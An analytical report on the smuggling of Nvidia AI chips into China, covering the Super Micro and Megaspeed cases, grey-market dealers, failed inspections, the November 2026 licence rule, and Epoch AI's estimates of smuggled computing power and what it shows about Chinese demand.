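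Even then, most of the missing 50,000 would remain unexplained. Epoch AI wrote in April that Megaspeed seemed to buy directly from Nvidia and from another server maker, Aivres, and that Megaspeed was apparently not Company-1. If that is right, the missing GPUs and the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers are largely separate. Together they make up about nine tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, so any total based on that list depends heavily on how many chips in these two cases reached China.

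Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which describes its business as "legitimate and lawful" and says it has procedures for complying with American export rules. Super Micro says it has blocked Megaspeed since February 2025, The Straits Times reports. Nvidia added Megaspeed to its own no-sell list in June 2025 and says it is cooperating with the US government.

Jensen Huang told Congress in early December 2026 that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips. The gap in Nvidia's own inventory should have raised suspicion, though it doesn't show where the chips went. Huang also testified that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened at the level of a "customer's customer's customer", according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026).

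Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, bought about $2bn of Nvidia's chips. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Singapore's police said they were also investigating the company. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

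### An open market inside China

Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so dealers can advertise them. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. Many sold only dozens of chips a month, but one vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

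By 2025 the deals were larger. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* summarises a Financial Times investigation based on sales contracts. Chinese distributors began selling B200s in May, about a month after Washington restricted the much weaker H20. Total sales of restricted chips exceeded $1 billion in about three months, and one reseller, Gate of the Era, accounted for nearly $400 million. Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion represents about 24,000 chips, or roughly $42,000 each.

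Some of these may be the same chips that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case, so adding the two figures could count some chips twice. The Financial Times found that Super Micro's servers were popular with resellers, though it also found machines from Dell and Asus. The three months it covered include the weeks in which $510 million worth of Super Micro's servers allegedly went to China.

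Resale prices can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. In one case, about 2,000 chips with an official price of about $50 million sold for $103 million, a mark-up of more than $26,000 per chip. In another, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, or about $10,000 extra per chip. Smugglers have to pay for freight, brokers and front companies out of the difference, but they can still make large profits.

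Nvidia argues that building data centres from smuggled products is "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because it provides service and support only for authorised ones. A company without that support will probably have more chips out of service at any time, and the problem should be worse for large, tightly connected systems than for separate eight-GPU servers. But some buyers paid twice the official price, so they evidently thought the chips were worth having. Grey-market demand seemed to fall when Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025. Epoch AI doesn't know whether it recovered after Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20.

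### Why inspections failed

The Super Micro case shows that a warehouse inspection may prove little. In August 2025, the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at Company-1, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors say these were dummies, non-working copies of servers that had already gone to China. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummies.

They tried the same deception on the government. The Department of Justice says surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker in December 2025 using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers before a Commerce Department inspection. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm while answering questions. An inspector who only compared serial numbers with a list would have found nothing wrong, so switching the servers on would have been a better test.

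The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has few people for this work, though it is growing. Congress gave it an extra $44 million, and the administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027. Gerut reports that the request would double the workforce devoted to export controls. The requested annual budget is smaller than the value of the servers that Company-1 allegedly sent to China in three weeks.

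The bureau announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor exports to China in the year to May 2026. Most of this was the $252 million that Applied Materials had to pay for shipping chipmaking equipment, rather than for smuggled GPUs. Investigations are also slow. American authorities began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, but prosecutors did not link the company to smuggling in an indictment until December 2026.

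### Checking where a chip is

Some members of Congress want location checks that use the chips themselves. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. Gerut lists it among several export-control bills pending in May 2026.

One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the answer within 5 milliseconds of sending the number, the chip can be no more than 500 kilometres away. It could be in a data centre in Johor, but not in Shenzhen. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds.

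A dummy server could not pass this test because it would not have the key. The owner of a smuggled chip could still disconnect it from the internet or block the messages. A missing reply would give inspectors a reason to visit, but they would not know where the chip was. The method would also be difficult to apply to chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to cooperate.

### The November 2026 licence rule

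In the Los Angeles case that EconoTimes describes, the shipments left the United States with paperwork that looked valid, because exports to Malaysia and Singapore did not require licences at the time. Under the November 2026 rule, advanced chips bound for either country, or for Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, need a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Officials can therefore examine a buyer and stop the sale before the chips leave.

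The new rule covers most of the transit countries named in the American cases. The Tampa shipments went through Thailand and Malaysia, and EarthMade's went through Malaysia and Singapore. But smugglers have already tried other routes. Liaw allegedly wanted to use a Japanese company for Megaspeed's order, and the rule doesn't cover Japan or Taiwan.

The exception for American buyers may be a larger weakness. The front company in the Tampa case was in Florida, EarthMade was in California and Hao Global was in Texas. If officials accept an American headquarters without checking who owns the company and who will use the chips, a similar front company could buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence. Where the rule does require a licence, officials will still have to judge whether the buyer's documents are genuine. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly fooled the manufacturer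 with false documents for more than a year.

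## How much has been smuggled and what it shows about the gap

Court cases and newspaper investigations reveal only part of the smuggling, so any total includes a guess about the rest. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Huawei's output in 2025 was equivalent to about 570,000 H100s.

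Every smuggled chip is diverted from a legitimate supply chain and ends up with a user in China. Epoch AI estimated the total at each of these two points and combined the results.

### From alleged diversions to a total

The export-side estimate starts from a list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. Taken at face value, these diversions total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Super Micro's servers account for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed's missing GPUs for 111,000. The largest other case involves Aperia, a Singaporean cloud company, and about 10,000 H100s. Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026).

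Epoch AI then ran simulations that drew each uncertain number at random from a plausible range. A calculation with middle values shows roughly how they work:

1. Some of the chips may never have reached China. The simulations allow for between half and all of Super Micro's servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing GPUs. Taking the halfway points leaves about 191,000 H100e.
2. Some allegations are false or exaggerated. If they are 80 percent accurate overall, 153,000 H100e remain.
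3. Investigators and reporters miss most smuggling. If they have detected 25 percent of it, the total is about 610,000.

The simulations gave a lower median, 530,000, probably because their ranges for individual cases are not centred on these halfway points.

The detection rate matters far more than the other adjustments. Epoch AI gives its range as 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. Starting from the same 153,000 H100e, these rates give very different totals:

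| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The 25 percent figure is based on research into detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 percent) and corporate fraud (about 33 percent). Epoch AI argues that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier transactions. But tax authorities can estimate what they usually miss by auditing a random sample of people, and there is no such sample of GPU servers.

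Applying the same 25 percent detection rate to every case is also questionable, because it implies that for each scheme as big as Super Micro's, about three more of that size remain hidden. A scheme involving 80,000 chips is much harder to hide than one involving 80. If Super Micro and Megaspeed were the only schemes of their size, and the 25 percent rate applied only to the smaller cases, the total would be about 225,000 H100e, which is below the published range.

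More recent reporting suggests a higher total. Grunewald cites an article in The Information that says a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, according to two people who know her. Chinese companies reportedly used these shipments to move about 240,000 banned chips into China. The price per chip is about the same as in the Super Micro case, so if the mix of models was also similar, the chips would be equivalent to about 420,000 H100s. Even if they included every chip in the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, the known total would still rise from 282,000 to about 450,000. The claim is unproven, and some of the shipments may date from 2026.

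### Counting the sellers

The estimate from the Chinese end multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI estimates that 38 to 150 dealers sold 204 to 12,000 chips each. Typical values within those ranges, about 75 dealers selling 1,560 chips each, give a total of about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that dealers handle about 82 percent of smuggled chips and that users arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to 144,000.

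The average is higher than this because one very large dealer can outsell dozens of small ones. For the months of the H20 ban in 2025, the model allows for dealers selling at a rate of 40,000 chips a year. That rate fits Gate of the Era, whose sales of nearly $400 million in about three months would be roughly 9,500 chips at $42,000 each. The model's median estimate for both years is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

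Dealer counts are a weak basis for estimating the total number of smuggled chips. Some dealers may advertise chips they don't have, and if dealers sell to one another, the same chip is counted more than once.

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion estimate. This narrows the range, because an extreme draw from one estimate is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other. Pooling the draws would have put the bottom of the range between 180,000 and 230,000 instead of at 290,000, and the top between 1.6 and 2.3 million.

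### Why the other estimates are similar

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk extended this work to 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the medians.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100e through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
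| CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | 136,000 | 216,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, each equivalent to more than two H100s, while ChinaTalk assumes that more of them were H100s.

The agreement offers only limited support because the estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the think tank's 2024 figure, and Epoch AI used the think tank's method and ranges in its dealer model. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the think tank's estimate, and ChinaTalk's analyst both commented on Epoch AI's work. Only the list of diversions adds much independent evidence.

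Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, expected only hundreds of controlled chips to reach China that year. For 2025 they forecast 5,500 if Chinese buyers tried to smuggle on a large scale, with a 95 percent range of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's median of 280,000 is above that range. They also expected about 14,000 GPUs to move in 2025 through schemes in which a real cloud company in a third country buys chips in bulk and sends many of them on to China. American officials now suspect Megaspeed of something similar.

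### Are Super Micro and Megaspeed the same chips?

Epoch AI counted the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, which dominate its list, separately. But the indictment that the Department of Justice announced on 8 December 2026 alleges that the Super Micro defendants also diverted servers for Megaspeed. The Straits Times still puts the whole scheme at over $2.5 billion, so prosecutors may have already counted those servers before they named Megaspeed as the customer.

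| Overlap | Known total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| None, as Epoch AI assumed | 282,000 |
| 1,000 servers with eight Blackwell GPUs each | about 264,000 |
| All of Megaspeed's missing GPUs | about 171,000 |

The middle row uses Liaw's alleged order through a Japanese company, which is the only order for Megaspeed whose size is known, and assumes it was completed.

A complete overlap is unlikely. Megaspeed had imported the missing GPUs, and a server that Company-1 bought and sent to China should not appear among Megaspeed's imports. The Korea Times quotes the US attorney as saying that the defendants acted "on behalf of, among others, Megaspeed and its customers", which also suggests that there were other buyers.

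Even a complete overlap would change the final estimate less than the detection rate does. It would lower the diversion median by nearly 30 percent, from 530,000 to about 375,000 H100e. The dealer model would not change, so the combined median would fall to roughly 550,000 to 580,000.

The known total would also fall to 171,000 if Megaspeed's GPUs never went to China. According to Grunewald, Nvidia later visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and said it had found "substantially" all of the chips. But two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case are another reason to be cautious about relying on a count alone.

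The allegation that most of the Super Micro servers left Southeast Asia has better support. Grunewald notes that running the servers in Thailand, where the reported buyer was based, would have taken more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

### A third of China's computing power

Epoch AI says the chips in known smuggling allegations equal about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself, which implies that those two sources supplied roughly 1.2 million H100e. Legal Nvidia purchases of about 441,000 H100e and Huawei's 2025 output of 570,000 would account for most of that. If another 660,000 H100e were smuggled, smuggled chips would make up 35 percent of a total of nearly 1.9 million. That share would be 19 percent at the low end of the smuggling estimate and 57 percent at the high end.

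These shares leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk includes them in its total of 2.8 million H100e. Its estimate of smuggled chips is also smaller, at 452,000 H100e, or 16 percent of that total. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

Smuggled chips probably matter more for training than for running models. CNAS's median estimate for 2024 is that they supplied 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year and 6 percent of the capacity for running models. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* quotes a less certain estimate from Grunewald that they provide between a tenth and a half of China's training capacity.

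### What a smuggled chip shows about demand

Smuggling is good evidence of unmet demand for Nvidia chips, because a company that pays up to twice the official price for a chip would presumably have bought it at the official price if it could. The number of chips smuggled understates that demand, because smugglers can move only so many. Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s when legal sales seemed possible, about seven times the number of chips that smugglers are thought to have brought in during 2025.

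It doesn't follow that China is short of accelerators in general. A company may buy smuggled chips because it can't get enough Ascends, or because it would rather have Nvidia's chips even if Ascends were plentiful. Prices suggest that the second motive alone could sustain much of the trade:

| Chip | Price per accelerator | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia chips, mid-2025 | $42,000 | $23,000 |
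| Ascend 910C in a CloudMatrix, 2025 | $20,800 | $26,000 |
| Smuggled B300, if it costs twice the official price | $80,000 | $35,000 |
| Ascend 950DT after the 2026 price rise | $32,000 | $63,000 |

In 2025, smuggled chips cost about as much as Ascends for the same computing power, though the CloudMatrix price includes networking. In 2026, a smuggled B300 at twice the official price would cost slightly more than half as much as a 950DT per H100e. Even if the 950DT were still $20,000, its old price, the B300 would be slightly cheaper per H100e. A company training models in 8-bit numbers could therefore have good reason to buy smuggled chips even if Huawei could fill every order.

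Companies that mainly generate text have less reason to buy smuggled B300s, which at these prices cost $10,000 per terabyte per second of memory bandwidth, compared with $8,000 for the 950DT. If such companies still buy them, they probably can't get enough 950DTs or don't want to move their software from CUDA. The 2026 figures are only a rough guide because they rest on Epoch AI's guesses at official prices and on resale mark-ups from earlier years.

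### Shortage or preference?

If Nvidia's chips sell at a premium because buyers can't get enough accelerators of any kind, Ascends should also sell above their official price, but if buyers specifically want Nvidia's chips, Ascends should be easy to buy. In 2026 Huawei raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent and still couldn't meet demand, which suggests a general shortage, although expensive memory explains part of the increase. Resale prices for Ascends would be better evidence, because Huawei may charge favoured customers less than others would pay.

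Who buys the smuggled chips also matters. A company that can get plenty of Ascends but pays extra for Nvidia chips must prefer them, whereas a company still waiting for Ascends may have no choice. DeepSeek had direct help from Huawei's engineers, yet Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that it generated most of its tokens on Western hardware. That suggests a preference for Nvidia, or at least difficulty with Huawei's software, but it doesn't show that the chips were smuggled.

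Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, may be a more direct example. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents showing that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. A drone distributor owns the servers and got them from a subsidiary of an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents. In another case, a broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance maker, according to Epoch AI. The appliance maker's motive is hard to judge without knowing who was going to use the chips and whether that user could have bought Ascends.

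The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* found that the B200 was both the most sought-after and the most widely available Nvidia chip on the black market. Distributors sold it to companies that supply data centres for Chinese AI groups. Its popularity is consistent with demand for training performance, but the B200 is also good value for running models.

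Some buyers evidently didn't need training performance. Grey-market demand seemed to fall when Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, although an H20 has only about 15 percent of an H100's computing power. H20s would hardly have satisfied a company that needed B200s for training, but they might have suited one generating text, because they have plenty of memory bandwidth and run CUDA. Other buyers may have delayed their purchases in the hope that Washington would soon allow better chips.

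Some companies may also want more of the chips they already have. A developer with a cluster of H100s can add more H100s without rewriting its software or dividing work between different kinds of chips. If this were a major motive, companies would still order many H100s even where B200s offered the same computing power for a similar price. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were older than Blackwell, which would fit this motive, but smugglers may have found older chips easier to obtain.

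A preference for Nvidia's chips explains the 2025 evidence at least as well as a general shortage does. The evidence for a general shortage is stronger in 2026, but it comes mainly from Huawei's order book and prices, and smuggling adds little to it.

### The case against reading much into smuggling

Nvidia long disputed that smuggling was happening. In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips (Caro, 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*). The schemes in the court cases used warehouses and freight companies, which can move systems too heavy to carry in a suitcase.

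Huang still defends Nvidia's conduct. Political Wire's *Jensen Huang Doesn’t Believe Chips Were Diverted* (2026) quotes his statement to House investigators that Nvidia had not "sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them to China. This concerns only what Nvidia believed about its customers, so it could be true whether smugglers moved 100,000 chips or a million. Caro argues that Nvidia built its business so that it never had to ask where its chips ended up.

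Nvidia's claim that data centres built from smuggled products are uneconomic matters more for the totals. If a quarter of smuggled chips sat broken or idle for lack of support, the rest would provide about 500,000 H100e instead of 660,000, and the smuggled share of China's total would fall from 35 to 29 percent.

Smuggling is better evidence of what Chinese companies want than of what Beijing thinks China needs. The government turned away most of the H200s that companies had ordered, which would have added far more computing power than smuggling did. Companies can be short of computing power while their government gives priority to Huawei's sales, so smuggling doesn't by itself prove a desperate national shortage.

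### Did smuggling fall as Huawei made more chips?

By Epoch AI's median estimates, smuggled computing power tripled from 159,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, even as Huawei's shipments of Ascend chips rose from about 507,000 to 805,000. Smuggling might have grown more slowly if the United States had not banned the H20, a legal alternative, in April 2025.

It is less clear whether smuggling is rising or falling in 2026. Prosecutors have disrupted several large operations, and Epoch AI thinks this may have reduced smuggling. Industry sources cited in OODA Loop's *Chinese AI companies dodge U.S. chip curbs by flying suitcases* said smuggling was already getting harder in 2025. Some Chinese companies responded by flying hard drives of data to countries where they could legally use Nvidia chips.

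On the other hand, legal imports hardly improved. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, or 2 percent of the two million that companies had ordered. American officials are now also restricting rentals abroad, which could push some of those customers back to smugglers. Smugglers also have routes that the November licence rule doesn't cover. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, and only Malaysia is on the rule's list. The shipments were worth only $13.4 million, but the group says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

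Smuggling could even grow because Nvidia's chips are improving. Grunewald and Aird predicted in 2023 that fixed American performance limits would make smuggling more attractive each year, because the best chips abroad would pull further ahead of those China could buy legally. Nvidia's B300 is 4.5 times as fast as the Ascend 950DT at 8-bit arithmetic, and its successor, Rubin, is 17.5 times as fast. A company could have more reason to buy a smuggled chip in 2027 than in 2025, even if Ascends were easier to get.

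Smuggling could fall because Huawei was filling the gap or because enforcement had improved, and grey-market prices would help to distinguish the two. If enforcement were the main cause, fewer chips would reach China and their prices would rise, whereas prices would fall if buyers were switching to Ascends.
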